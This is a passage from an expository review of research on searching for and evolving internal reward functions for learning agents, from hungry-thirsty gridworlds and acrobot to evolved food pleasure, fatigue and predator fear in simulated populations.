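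Researchers disagree about whether it is better for the agent to run between the boxes or wait beside one. The agent with the best reward ran back and forth, whereas the agent with the best fitness-based reward mostly waited. Singh and colleagues had chosen the closing probability to make running worthwhile, because an open box takes 10 steps to close on average, which is longer than the average trip between boxes. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, calculated a 0.684 probability that the nearest box closes before the agent could reach the other one, and concluded that waiting is the optimal policy.

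The distances that Dabney and Barto list actually give a probability of about 0.57, but this does not show whether running or waiting brings in more food. An agent that waits eats about once every 12 steps, since it needs two steps to open the box and eat and then ten for the box to close. If its moves never fail, an agent that runs between boxes 5 steps apart eats about every 10 steps, including the occasional wait when it arrives. For boxes 7, 10 and 15 steps apart, it eats about every 11, 13 and 17 steps. So running is better in half of the environments and waiting in the other half, and on average the two habits bring in nearly the same amount of food. Most of the best reward's advantage may therefore come from how quickly the agent learns rather than from the running.

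### Relaxing the agent's limits

If rewards of this kind make up for an agent's limitations, their benefit should change as the limitations do. In Sorg's thesis, for example, the novelty reward helped the worm-hunting bird only at intermediate planning depths. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) had already reported that result in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, and they expect the same pattern for other kinds of limitation.

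Sorg and colleagues also tried a task they had not designed. The *acrobot* is a simulated two-link arm that hangs from a fixed joint. The agent can apply force only at the joint between the links, and it has to swing the tip above a line. The designer's objective is to finish 50 attempts in as few steps as possible, so the standard reward is −1 per step. The agent learns by Q-learning, but because the arm's angles and speeds vary continuously, it has to group similar situations together. They varied how fine these groups were and searched over rewards that combined a constant with the height of the tip.

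At the coarsest division, extra reward for height did not help, because the agent could not represent situations well enough to use it. It helped at every finer division, including the finest. This is consistent with the bird experiment. A bird that plans 8 steps ahead has no limitation left in its small world, but an acrobot that divides situations more finely generalises less from each experience and still learns by an imperfect method. Sorg and colleagues found that, from many starting points, improving the reward raised performance more than tuning the division further.

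The absolute size of rewards also matters for the hungry-thirsty agent, at least at first, because it compares what it receives with estimates that start near zero. It doesn't matter for the bird, which calculates the best plan afresh at each step and would choose the same plan if all the rewards were multiplied by ten. Sorg and colleagues therefore needed to search only over the proportions of the bird's reward mixture.

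### Evolving the rule instead of listing it

Exhaustive search soon becomes impossible. If the reward in the hungry-thirsty world could also depend on the agent's position, it would consist of 144 numbers instead of four. Even with two possible values for each number, there would be about 2 × 10⁴³ reward functions to test.

Niekum and colleagues (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, replaced the list with simulated evolution. They used *genetic programming*, which evolves a population of small computer programs. Each program calculates a reward and is scored by how well agents perform when they learn from that reward. The next generation includes altered copies of the better programs. The programming system they used can in principle express any computable function, so nobody has to specify the form of the reward in advance. In experiments that included the hungry-thirsty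 world, agents learned better from the evolved rewards than from the obvious reward for the task.

Niekum and colleagues say that such a search should be especially useful when agents face a distribution of environments, when the environment changes during an agent's life, and when lives are short. The hungry-thirsty world is an example of the first case, the step condition of the boxes experiment of the second, and Sorg's fish-or-bait world of the third.

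Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, later combined a small search with a more powerful learner, a deep neural network that learned to play the video game Pong from the pixels on the screen. In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. Each reward function assigned 0 or 1 to each of three regions of the screen (behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the agent's own paddle), and at each moment the agent received the value of the region the ball was in. This allowed eight possible reward functions. The search started with three of them, then repeatedly discarded the worst and added new ones until one was left for each of three goals.

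When the search selected for winning, the surviving reward function rewarded the agent whenever the ball was behind the opponent, as expected. When it selected for "cooperation", meaning keeping the ball in play as long as possible, the surviving function rewarded the agent when the ball was between the paddles, as one might expect, but also when it was behind the opponent, which ends the rally. When it selected for losing, the surviving function gave no reward at all. An agent that never receives a reward learns nothing, and a Pong player that has learned nothing loses nearly every point. Several other reward functions that were too confusing to learn from did about as well, and Muszyński and colleagues broke ties at random. A reward function can therefore survive the search without giving the agent any motive to do what the search selects for.

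### Rewards tuned to one learner

The main criticism of these searches is that a reward may suit only the learner used to find it. Booth, Knox and colleagues examined this problem in the hungry-thirsty world in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Their computational experiments confirmed that rewards can be *overfitted* to a learning algorithm and its settings, so a reward chosen because it works well with one algorithm may work poorly with another. They then observed experts designing rewards by their usual trial and error and found overfitting there too.

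This criticism applies to the original search. Singh and colleagues tested every reward with one kind of learner and scored each reward by its best result across learning settings. Their ranking therefore does not show how well the top-ranked reward would do under less favourable settings, or with an animal's way of learning.

Booth and colleagues also identify a mistake that experts make regardless of the algorithm. Experts tend to judge how good each situation and action is by itself and assign rewards accordingly, but the agent maximises the total reward. In the invented round trip above, the agent spent 3 of the 20 steps fed, 8 hungry and thirsty, and 9 hungry but not thirsty. A designer might reasonably give 1 for being fed, 0.5 for being only hungry and 0 for being both hungry and thirsty. These rewards rank the three states correctly, but the round trip earns 7.5 while 20 steps beside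 the water earn 10, so the agent learns to stay beside the water and not eat.

Dabney and Barto had found an extreme case of the same problem. In a simple world of three rooms with a goal, they calculated the true value of every state under the best policy and gave the agent these values as its reward. The agent did no better than it did with random negative rewards, apparently because it found a loop of fairly good states and circled in it instead of going to the goal. When they rewarded increases in value, along with reaching the goal, the agent was among the best they tested. So even perfectly accurate values can make a very bad reward if the agent receives them just for being in a state.

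Overfitting is more serious in some experiments than in others. Dabney and Barto retested the best boxes reward from the exhaustive search with a learner it had not been selected for. This learner bases its estimates on the actions it is likely to take rather than on the best ones. The better an action seems, the more often it chooses it, whereas the original learner almost always chose the best. Agents with the searched reward obtained 13,374 units of fitness in total, compared with 11,847 for agents with a simple reward based on fitness, so the searched reward kept an advantage of about 13 per cent.

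In the acrobot task, the best reward was approximately the height of the tip minus 0.1 at all the divisions that Sorg and colleagues tested. They also swapped rewards between the dark-room and windy worlds, where the agent has a faulty model. The dark-room agent ate 0.0896 worms per step with the reward found for the windy world, practically the same as with its own. Rounded weights of 0.25 for eating, −1 for failed predictions and 0.05 for seldom-tried actions also worked well in both worlds. However, both worlds used the same kind of agent, so these swaps tested a change of world, not a change of learner. By contrast, the best reward in Sorg's fish-or-bait world reversed when lives became slightly longer.

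A related problem affects rewards that a program infers from human preferences. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) points out that researchers usually judge such a reward by the agent that was training while the reward was being learned. Some of these rewards fail when a new agent is trained on them from scratch, and how badly they fail can depend on the design of the reward model and the examples of behaviour it learned from. The paper therefore recommends testing learned rewards by training new agents with them. Singh and colleagues' searches already do this, because each simulated life begins with an agent that has learned nothing.

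Overfitting is a defect for an engineer who wants to reuse a reward, but less clearly one for an animal, which inherits its rewards together with its way of learning. Singh and colleagues predicted that rewards would adapt to the learner. Overfitting is a problem, though, for anyone using the simulation to draw conclusions about animals. The value of −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty suits Q-learning with estimates that start at zero, and there is no reason to expect the same number in a vole. It is safer to conclude that thirst needs some penalty, since every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized it, and the need follows from the delay between drinking and eating, which is a feature of the world.

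### Whether evolution would find the best reward

An exhaustive search can show which of the listed rewards is best for a given learner and how fitness varies among them. The narrow fitness peak across thirst penalties is visible only because Singh and colleagues tested bad penalties as well as good ones. But the search tests every candidate regardless of how the others did, with no equivalent of descent from parent to offspring, so it cannot show that a population would arrive at the best one.

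It also has much more information than selection does. In the boxes experiment, Singh and colleagues averaged each reward's fitness over 200 environments. With 54,000 candidates, that is 10.8 million lives in each condition, before they varied the learning settings. They also chose which values to test from earlier experience with the boxes world. In a natural population, a new variant begins with a single carrier, which may die early or be born next to food for reasons unrelated to its reward.

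Dabney and Barto tried a gradual search, starting from a random reward and repeatedly making small changes in whichever direction raised fitness. They found that such a search can get stuck on a reward that no small change improves, and that this happens more often as the task becomes more complex. In the hungry-thirsty world, an agent with a completely random reward was also very unlikely to eat at all within a reasonable time, and if it never ate, there was no way to tell which change would help. Dabney and Barto had to add random jumps to get past this problem. With the jumps, their method took a little over 100 rounds to find a reward nearly as good as the one from the exhaustive search. An animal population does not face quite the same problem, since its ancestors must already have fed themselves well enough to breed.

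## Early populations with an inherited sense of good and bad

In a living population, unlike in an exhaustive search, an agent inherits its reward function from its parents, perhaps with a mutation, and has to survive while it learns. Ackley and Littman (1992) simulated such a population in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*. Their agents inherit a neural network that rates how good their situation is, and they learn from the ratings. Several groups took up the idea over the next twenty years, differing mainly in what else their agents could inherit.

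### A world with plants and carnivores

The world is a grid containing plants to eat, carnivores, trees that offer shelter, and walls. Mitchell gives a textbook account of the rules in *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms*. At each step an agent moves to one of the four neighbouring cells, and the result depends on what is there. Eating gives the agent energy. It dies if its energy runs too low or a carnivore catches it. Once it has enough energy it can reproduce, either by copying its genome with occasional mutations or by mixing it with the genome of a nearby agent. An agent's fitness is just the number of offspring it leaves, as in some later simulations with births and deaths. The designers wrote no formula for it.

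The genome is a string of 336 bits, four for each of 84 weights, which are the numbers that determine how a neural network turns inputs into outputs. Some of the weights belong to the *evaluation network*, which takes in the agent's situation, including what it can see and how much energy it has, and outputs a single number for how good that situation is. The rest belong to the *action network*, which takes in the same situation and outputs a move. The evaluation network stays the same throughout the agent's life. The action network changes as the agent learns, but offspring inherit its original weights, so they don't inherit what the agent learned.

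The internal reward is the change in the evaluation from one step to the next:

reward = E(situation now) − E(situation one step ago)

Suppose an agent's evaluation is 0.3 on open ground and 0.7 beside a plant. Moving to the plant gives a reward of 0.4, which makes that move more likely the next time the agent is in the same position. Moving away gives −0.4. The agent can't accumulate reward by going back and forth, because the gains and losses cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping.

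This rule judges each move only by the situation that immediately follows. The vole in the earlier example needed several trips before any value reached the hedge, but an agent in this world can inherit an evaluation network that rates the hedge highly from the start. The network therefore partly serves as a value function. A rating such as "being near food is good" assigns value to a means to eating, and it comes from selection rather than the agent's own experience.

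### Evolution alone and learning alone

To separate the effects of evolution and learning, Ackley and Littman compared five kinds of population:

- agents that evolve and learn;
- agents that evolve but whose action networks never change during life;
- agents that learn but never reproduce;
- agents with fixed random networks, which neither evolve nor learn;
- agents that ignore what they see and move at random.

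They ran each kind of population 100 times, stopping when every agent was dead or a million steps had passed. According to Mitchell, populations with both evolution and learning lasted longest, but only slightly longer than those with learning alone. Populations with evolution alone did far worse, and 60 per cent of them were extinct by about step 1,500. They barely outlasted populations with fixed random networks, and both did considerably worse than agents moving at random. One possible reason is that an agent with a bad fixed network repeats the same mistake, such as walking into a wall, while an agent moving at random eventually gets away.

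Ackley and Littman suggested that a good evaluation is easier to find than a good rule for action. If so, some agents in the learning-only populations happened to start with a usable evaluation network and learned from it how to act. These populations never reproduced, so each lasted as long as its longest-lived founder, and one such agent could make a population last a long time. The survival figures are therefore good evidence that learning from an innate evaluation helps, but only weak evidence that selection improved the evaluations.

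### Selection on ratings and selection on behaviour

One unusually long-lived population provides better evidence about selection. Mitchell says the run lasted almost 9 million generations, but she dates its events by time step, so she probably means time steps rather than generations.

Ackley and Littman measured how fast different parts of the genome changed. Mutations occur equally often in every part, so if a part changes slowly, agents with mutations there must have tended to die early or leave few offspring. They tracked genes that affect how an agent rates food, genes that affect how it acts towards food, and genes with no function that they had added. The genes with no function changed fastest, as expected. During the first 600,000 steps, the rating genes changed most slowly, which suggests that selection was removing more mutations from them than from the action genes. After that,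 the action genes changed most slowly.

Ackley and Littman attributed this to the agents' need to learn. Early agents had to learn to approach food, and could do so only if their evaluation network rated being near food as good. Later, mutations produced agents that approached food from birth, and these agents had less use for the rating. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, pointed out that nobody had completely analysed the effect or measured its strength. Ackley and Littman's analysis also followed only one population.

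### Shielding

Once good behaviour is innate, selection may fail to remove a bad evaluation, an effect Ackley and Littman call *shielding*. Agents in the long-lived population inherited both a skill at evading carnivores and a poorly adapted learning system. Because they did not need to learn the skill, the faulty system apparently had little effect on their fitness.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. An agent meets three carnivores in its life and survives each meeting only if it flees. After each escape it learns from its evaluation, which doubles the odds that it will flee next time if the evaluation is good and halves them if it is bad. If newborns flee with even odds, about 27 per cent of agents with the good evaluation survive all three meetings (1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5), compared with about 3 per cent of those with the bad one (1/2 × 1/3 × 1/5), so selection would soon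 remove the bad evaluation. If newborns instead flee with odds of 1,000 to 1, the survival rates are 99.8 and 99.3 per cent. With a difference of only half a percentage point, mutation may spoil the evaluation faster than selection can repair it.

In this example the shield works only because the agents meet few carnivores. Ten halvings reduce odds of 1,000 to 1 to about even, so an agent with the bad evaluation would eventually unlearn its innate skill. If a mutation damages the skill, the agent also cannot relearn it. Ackley and Littman partly attribute the population's eventual extinction to shielding.

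Shielding is a second way an inherited reward can depart from fitness. In Sorg's experiments, the best rewards departed from fitness because the difference helped a limited agent, whereas a shielded evaluation does so without any benefit, because selection no longer corrects it. We couldn't tell from an animal's odd liking alone which of these had produced it.

### When an inherited evaluation pays

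In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin took it as a fact of physiology that animals continue what benefits them and stop what harms them. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) argue that an animal can do this only if it can tell benefit from harm, and that feeling pleasure in beneficial conditions is "quite an evolutionary achievement". They call the mechanism for telling them apart a *motivation system*. An animal might learn one motivation system under the guidance of another, but not every system can be learned this way, so at least one has to be innate.

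Batali and Grundy also noticed that Ackley and Littman had made the evaluation fairly easy to evolve, because the evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs, and these determined which agents died and which reproduced. Batali and Grundy removed these inputs. Their worlds have no food, predators or space, and no boundary between the agent's body and its surroundings. A world has 16 numbered states, four actions, a rule for which state follows each action, and a fitness of −1, 0 or 1 for each state. The agent receives the number of its current state in binary, but no information about fitness.

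Batali and Grundy compared three designs, each with a learning version and an innate version whose networks never change:

- In the direct design, a network turns the current state into an action. The learning version has an inherited evaluation network, which scores the state that follows. A score above 0.5 makes the action more likely next time, and any other score makes it less likely.
- In the prediction design, a network scores every possible action, and the agent favours the highest score. The learning version trains this network to predict the output of the evaluation network.
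- In the model design, one network predicts the state that would follow each action, and an evaluation network scores the predictions. The learning version corrects the predictions by comparing them with what actually happens.

Each population had 60 agents, and Batali and Grundy ran each combination of design and world ten times. The learners met every state 100 or 500 times. Since fitness was an average over the whole life, mistakes made while learning counted against them. The following are the average fitnesses after 200 generations, with 500 meetings for the learners:

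| Design | Count-flip | Mod-inc | Small-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, innate | 0.685 | 0.447 | 0.441 |
| Direct, learning | 0.627 | 0.499 | 0.632 |
| Prediction, innate | 0.771 | 0.594 | 0.536 |
| Prediction, learning | 0.616 | 0.430 | 0.545 |
| Model, innate | 0.534 | 0.333 | 0.383 |
| Model, learning | 0.479 | 0.294 | 0.545 |

Learning reliably helped only in small-world, and even there it made no significant difference to the prediction design. In the other two worlds, the innate prediction design had the highest average.

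This is because each world has one rule for which states are good or bad and another for where actions lead. In small-world, a state is good if its number is a multiple of 4 and bad if it is one more than a multiple of 4. Each action moves the agent one, two or three states ahead, depending on the remainder when the state number plus the action number is divided by 3. Together, these two simple rules produce a pattern of best actions that repeats only every 12 states. An innate policy has to evolve the whole pattern, whereas a learner can inherit the rule for good and bad states in its evaluation network and learn the rule for movement from experience.

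In count-flip, unlike in small-world, an evaluation adds little. Each action flips one binary digit and fitness depends on how many digits are 1, so an agent does well by flipping a 0 when there are few 1s and a 1 when there are many. This behaviour is easy to evolve directly. In mod-inc, fitness depends on the remainder when the state number is divided by 3, which is hard to work out from binary digits, so the evaluation is also hard to evolve. Batali and Grundy confirmed the contrast by measuring how much fitness varies between states with similar binary numbers. The result was 0.42 in small-world, 0.57 in count-flip and 0.60 in mod-inc.

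So an inherited evaluation can help even if the world never changes. Robson and Robalino explained the reward channel by novelty, but these worlds stayed the same in every generation. In small-world, the evaluation helped because a sense of what was good evolved more easily than knowledge of what to do. Even so, learning became less necessary over time. In one run of the prediction design, newborns in generation 400 did better than agents in generation 20 had after all their learning.

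Batali and Grundy also ran populations in which every newborn started with random weights in the network that learns, so no agent could inherit good behaviour. Fitness fell sharply. In the prediction design, however, the evaluation networks tracked fitness more closely than they had when behaviour was heritable. This would be expected from shielding, because an inaccurate evaluation lowers an agent's fitness more when the agent has no innate behaviour. In the direct design, the evaluations were about as accurate as before.

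### Useful errors

The evolved evaluations were never very accurate. In the direct design, the correlation between an evaluation network's output and fitness levelled off at about 0.25 in count-flip, 0.4 in mod-inc and 0.7 in small-world. Batali and Grundy argue that many of the errors were useful.

Before learning, the most likely action of one small-world agent of the direct design led to a good state from 5 of the 16 states and to a bad one from 4. After learning, it led to a good state from 10 and to a bad one from none. The agent's evaluation network gave high scores to all four good states, but also to states 2, 10 and 14, which have a fitness of 0. From state 12, two actions lead to state 13, which is bad, and the others lead to states 14 and 15, which are neutral. Because the network overrated state 14, the agent learned to go there from state 12 and avoided state 13.

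An accurate evaluation would have done worse here because the learning rule treats every outcome as either right or wrong. A network that scored neutral states at 0.5 or less would have discouraged all four actions alike. The overrating compensated for this crude rule, much as the rewards in Sorg's thesis compensated for a limited ability to look ahead.

This error may have evolved partly because it was easy to find, and not only because it was useful. An agent of the prediction design had almost the same evaluations. In both cases the network gave high scores to every even-numbered state except state 6. "Even numbers are good" is an easy rule for a network that receives binary digits, because it depends only on the last digit.

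An agent of the model design had even stranger evaluations. Its model always predicted that the next state would be numbered 8 or higher. Each state in small-world has the same fitness as the one eight places away, so this left the agent with half as many states to tell apart. Its evaluation network scored states 0 and 4 near zero although both are good, but this did no harm because the model never predicted either state. Anyone who studied the evaluation network by itself would wrongly conclude that the agent was indifferent to some of the best states in its world.

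### Evolved valence in changing worlds

Ackley and Littman's agents did not need a good evaluation once they had the right innate behaviour. In *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents* (2005), Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues argue that such a population is in danger if its world changes. They define *valency* as the goodness or badness that an individual attaches to the feedback from its behaviour.

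Their agent has almost no surroundings. It has an internal drive, such as energy, with ten levels from 0.1 to 1.0. The drive loses a tenth of its value at each step, and each action raises it by 0.1, lowers it by 0.1 or leaves it unchanged. The genome specifies a reward for changes in the agent's internal state, and the agent learns the value of each action by Q-learning. One version of the genome lists the rewards as numbers from 0 to 10, and another encodes a small neural network whose output is −1, 0 or 1. In the list version no reward is negative, so a bad outcome is one with a smaller reward than the alternatives. Damoulas and colleagues instead evolved agents that inherit the action values themselves and never learn.

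In a stable world with one drive, all three kinds of population produced perfect agents, though the learners had higher average fitness. With two drives and a test that required the best action every time, the populations without learning had produced no perfect agent after 50,000 generations.

Damoulas and colleagues then reversed the effects of the actions in every generation, so that whatever had raised a drive now lowered it. Both kinds of learner adapted after some early fluctuations, but the populations without learning remained erratic, and their fitness dropped suddenly at each change even when changes came only every 600 generations. The reversal makes an inherited action value, something like "action 1 is good", false, but the learners inherit something like "a rise in energy is good", which is still true.

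This supports the idea that rewards should hold what is constant while learning handles what varies, but the experiment separates the two very cleanly, since the effects of actions changed only between lives and the drives always meant the same thing. Mistakes made during learning also didn't reduce fitness, because the agents practised for at least 10,000 cycles before the test that determined it. For Batali and Grundy's learners, every mistake reduced fitness. Damoulas (2004), in *Evolving A Sense Of Valency*, the master's thesis behind the project, found that the evolved rewards also varied strongly with the fitness function and with how heavily the agent discounted later reward.

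Snel and Hayes (2008), in *Evolution of Valence Systems in an Unstable Environment*, asked whether an evolved valence system should respond to the agent's internal drives, to its perceptions of the outside world, or to both. Systems that received the drives did significantly better than those that didn't, and systems that received only the drives did better than those that received both. Adding perceptions may have hurt performance because an inherited liking for a particular sight becomes misleading when the environment changes, whereas low energy always means that the agent needs food. Extra inputs also give evolution more weights to set, and Batali and Grundy had attributed the slow progress of their innate model design to larger networks.

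### Shaping rewards for robots

Stefan Elfwing, Eiji Uchibe, Kenji Doya and a colleague evolved rewards for the Cyber Rodent, a small wheeled robot that forages for battery packs. In *Co-evolution of Shaping Rewards and Meta-parameters in Reinforcement Learning* (2008), they kept the main task reward fixed and evolved an additional potential-based reward, along with the learning rate, the discount on later reward and the amount of random action. They ran the evolution in simulation and then transferred the results to the robot.

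Because the added reward was potential-based, the robot could evolve a liking for the sight of a battery as a step towards reaching it, but it could not evolve a lasting interest in anything the main reward ignored. The learning settings could also evolve, which matters because Booth and colleagues showed that a reward may suit only the settings used to find it. In this experiment the reward and the settings could adapt to each other, as they presumably do in animals.

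A later paper, *Darwinian Embodied Evolution of the Learning Ability for Survival* (2011), used a setup closer to Ackley and Littman's world. Each robot hosted a population of virtual agents that took turns controlling it. Agents reproduced by exchanging genomes when they met, and those with more energy at that moment were more likely to leave offspring. Reward functions, learning settings and the rule for switching between basic behaviours evolved together.

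### What was free to evolve

The studies give different impressions of how useful an inherited evaluation is, partly because they left different things free to evolve.

| Study | Free to evolve | Fixed by the designers |
|---|---|---|
| Ackley and Littman | Evaluation network; starting action network | Learning rule; network layout; inputs, including health and energy |
| Batali and Grundy | Evaluation network; starting weights of the network that learns | Learning rule; network layout; inputs, with no signals from the body |
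| Damoulas and colleagues | Reward for changes in the drives | Learning rule; drives; starting action values |
| Snel and Hayes | Valence system | Whether it received drives, perceptions or both |
| Elfwing and colleagues, 2008 | Shaping reward; learning settings | Main reward; potential-based form of the shaping |

In the first two studies in the table, innate behaviour could evolve alongside the evaluation, and it gradually took over some of the evaluation's function. Damoulas and colleagues started every learner with the same value of 1 for every action. No learner could inherit a useful habit, so shielding could not occur, and selection always favoured accurate rewards. Their experiment therefore can't settle their disagreement with Ackley and Littman. A test would need to let the starting values evolve together with the reward, in a world that stays stable long enough for habits to become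 innate and then changes. If the evaluations had decayed during the stable period, the agents would have nothing to learn from after the change.

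## Evolving food pleasure, fatigue and fear

In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, described in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), an agent inherits a reward function and some of its parent's energy, but starts life with a random neural network and has to learn how to feed itself. Shielding can't occur because, unlike Ackley and Littman's agents, these agents can't inherit good behaviour. As in Ackley and Littman's world, there is no explicit fitness score, and reward functions spread only through birth and death. The whole reward function evolves, whereas Doya's earlier work on the Cyber Rodent evolved additions to a fixed main reward.

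### An energy budget

The world is a walled, two-dimensional enclosure with up to 100 items of food. New food appears at random places. Each agent is a disc that moves by pushing with its left and right sides. It senses the nearest objects in a 120-degree arc in front of it and eats by touching food with the front of its body.

At each step an agent's energy changes by

n − 0.00002|a| − 0.001,

where n is the number of items it eats and |a| is the strength of its motor output, which is at most about 113. The last term is the cost of staying alive. One item of food pays for 1,000 steps of lying still, but for only about 300 steps at full power.

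Energy affects both birth and death. The probability that an agent with energy e has a child at a given step is

b(e) = 0.0004 / (1 + exp(−0.1e)),

which rises from 0.0002 at zero energy towards 0.0004. The probability that it dies is

h(t, e) = A / (1 + B exp(Ce)) + D exp(Gt),

where t is its age and the capital letters are positive constants. The first term is hunger, which becomes less dangerous as energy rises. The second is ageing, and it grows exponentially. Since the birth rate can at most double, an agent that eats well benefits mainly by living longer. The child appears near its parent and takes 40 per cent of the parent's energy. If ten randomly chosen spots are all occupied, the birth fails, so it helps to live somewhere uncrowded.

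Kanagawa and Doya did not write a fitness formula, but they chose these curves and adjusted how much energy the agents used until populations survived. When they increased the energy used for movement by 50%, 5 of 10 trial populations died out within about a million steps, and all 10 did when they raised it to twice the original amount.

### Food and movement

An agent's internal reward at each step is

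r = w_food n + 0.01 w_act |a|.

The weights w_food and w_act are fixed for life. A child inherits its parent's weights with random changes, most of them small and a few very large. Kanagawa and Doya expect the two terms to correspond to food pleasure and fatigue, and they compare the reward function to what neuroscientists call "liking". The "fatigue" depends only on present effort, so it does not build up as tiredness does. Energy does not appear in the formula, so wasting it lowers an agent's reward only if the agent has inherited a negative movement weight.

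Each run began with 50 agents whose weights were close to zero, and it lasted about 10 million steps, or 300 to 400 generations. In all five baseline runs, the food weight became positive in nearly all of the last 5,000 agents, and it was usually above 4. Mutation alone would have spread the weights both above and below zero, so selection must have favoured a liking for food. An agent's preferences depend only on the proportions of its rewards, so the value of 4 means little without the other weights.

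The movement weight was less predictable. In three runs it became slightly negative, which saves energy by discouraging movement. In the other two it became strongly positive, even though rewarding movement leads the agent to burn energy it could have used to survive.

Kanagawa and Doya guess that a reward for movement helps newborns. An agent rewarded only for food has nothing to learn from until it happens to eat. With a positive movement weight, it immediately learns to keep moving, which sometimes brings it to food. This is plausible because the average baseline agent lived 6,310 steps and updated its policy once every 1,024 steps, so it had only about six chances to improve before it died. Small penalties for hungry steps helped the agent in the hungry-thirsty world for a similar reason.

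The same reward becomes a nuisance once the agent knows how to forage. Meals are hundreds of steps apart, while the movement reward arrives at every step. Suppose both weights are 4 and full effort counts as only 1 in the formula. A thousand steps of full effort then earn 40, ten times as much as a meal. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that rewards or learning settings may need to change between childhood and adulthood, but the weights are fixed for life. They did not directly test the guess about newborns. One test would be to give newborns a network that already moves about and see whether a positive reward for movement still evolves.

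### When food is easy to get

Kanagawa and Doya then changed the size of the enclosure, which changed how densely food grew, and the places where food appeared.

| World | Average lifetime in steps | Food eaten per step | Food weight | Movement weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 120,668 | 0.0045 | Slightly positive, rarely large | No clear tendency |
| Baseline | 6,310 | 0.001 | Positive, mostly above 4 | Strongly positive or slightly negative |
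| Large | 5,718 | 0.0008 | Positive | Positive or negative, a little lower than baseline |
| Food gathered in the centre | 74,318 | 0.0039 | Almost no evolution | Almost no evolution |
| Food that moves from corner to corner | 6,794 | 0.00096 | Positive | Mostly negative in all five runs |

In the small world and the one with central food, agents ate about four times as much as in the baseline, and the weights changed very little. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that selection is weak where food is plentiful, since even an agent with poor rewards gets enough to eat. Long lives may also have slowed evolution by reducing the number of births, which gave mutation and selection far fewer chances to change the weights. A run of 10 million steps contains about 1,600 average lifetimes in the baseline world but only 85 in the small one. If the small world stayed at its limit of 200 agents, there were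 roughly 17,000 births, compared with more than 200,000 in the baseline. Comparing the worlds after the same number of births would separate the two effects.

The world with moving food is about as hard as the baseline, but none of its five runs produced a strong liking for movement, compared with two of the five baseline runs. Kanagawa and Doya take this as support for the idea that learning matters more when food is in a particular place, which favours rewards that save energy. But if two of the ten runs were going to develop the liking in either world, both would be baseline runs by chance 22 per cent of the time. The thousands of agents within each run add little to the comparison because they are all related.

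### Poor food and poison

In two further worlds, some items were less useful than ordinary food. Poor food supplied 0.2 units of energy instead of 1. Poison took energy away, but the paper gives the change as −0.4 in its methods and −0.6 in its results. Agents could tell these items from ordinary food by sight, and each kind had its own inherited weight.

The weight for ordinary food again became strongly positive. The weight for poor food varied widely and was more often negative than positive, even though eating poor food always helps. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that disliking poor food could keep an agent free to look for better food. If so, this is another reward that differs from fitness because the difference is useful.

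The poison result is harder to explain this way. In most runs, agents evolved a positive weight for poison, though a smaller one than for food. The enclosure held up to 40 items of poison and 120 of food. An agent that ate both indiscriminately would lose between 13 and 20 per cent of the energy it got from food, depending on which value for poison is right. Populations survived despite this loss.

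Selection may have been too weak to remove the liking for poison. Kanagawa and Doya say that less important rewards can vary widely, as human preferences do, while the reward for ordinary food remains stable. Alternatively, a liking for poison might help newborns by rewarding them more often for approaching and eating things. With so few runs, a majority of positive weights could be due to chance, so it doesn't favour the second explanation. If selection was merely weak, the liking brings no benefit, like a shielded evaluation, although these agents had no innate skill to shield it.

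### Fear of predators

An animal killed by a predator learns nothing from the encounter, so Kanagawa and Doya (2025) argue in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* that animals need an innate fear of predators. They added predators to a larger version of their world to see whether such a fear would evolve. The original and revised versions of the paper contain partly different experiments.

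Prey eat food items, and predators eat prey by touching them with the mouth, which gives them 60 per cent of the victim's energy. Prey need 20 to 30 units of energy to reproduce and predators need 240 to 260. Both kinds of agent inherit a reward function and learn from scratch. In the revised version, the reward is

r = w_eat n + 0.01 w_act |f|/F + 0.1 w_prey s_prey + 0.1 w_pred s_pred,

where n is the number of items or prey eaten and |f|/F is effort as a fraction of the maximum. The term s_pred is the closeness of the nearest visible predator, from 0 when the agent sees none to 1 when the two touch, and s_prey is the same for prey. If w_pred is −20, a prey agent loses 1 unit of reward at every step that it sees a predator at a closeness of 0.5. This negative weight is what Kanagawa and Doya call fear. A positive w_prey makes prey seek each other's company, and they call it a social reward.

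This is strictly an aversion to seeing predators. The sensors face forwards, so a prey agent can end the penalty by turning round, even if the predator is still close behind. Turning round usually helps an agent that keeps moving forwards, because it then moves away from the predator. But the agent could learn to turn merely because this removes the predator from view. Kanagawa and Doya note in the first version that this fear gave little protection against predators approaching from behind.

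Five populations ran for 10.24 million steps each, long enough for 473 to 501 generations of prey but only 47 to 59 of predators. All the populations evolved a liking for eating. The prey also evolved a liking for movement in every run, but the predators' movement weight could be positive or negative, perhaps because predators have fewer chances to eat and need to save energy.

Fear was the more common outcome in three of the five runs. In the other two, most prey had positive weights for seeing predators and strongly positive weights for seeing other prey. Kanagawa and Doya hypothesize that staying together protected these prey well enough to replace individual escape. In the same two runs, the predators' weight for seeing prey stayed near zero. Predators have less need for a reward for seeing prey if the prey approach them anyway.

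In the first run, the prey split into two lineages after about 5 million steps. One lineage mostly liked the sight of predators and lived in larger groups. The other disliked predators, turned more sharply when it met them, and spent more time alone. The fearful lineage became the larger one between 8 and 9 million steps. The family trees from the other four runs also contain prey with positive weights and prey with negative ones. The same predators therefore led to opposite feelings, in functional terms, among prey that lived side by side. Whether an animal has an inherited fear of its predator also depends on what other defence it has, so an observer could not infer the fear just from knowing that the predator exists.

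Weak selection may also explain some of this variety. According to the first version, predators with mouths of ordinary size ate only about 1 per cent of prey. A perfect fear would have saved at most one prey in a hundred, and it could have reduced the time the others spent feeding.

### Hungrier mouths and scarcer food

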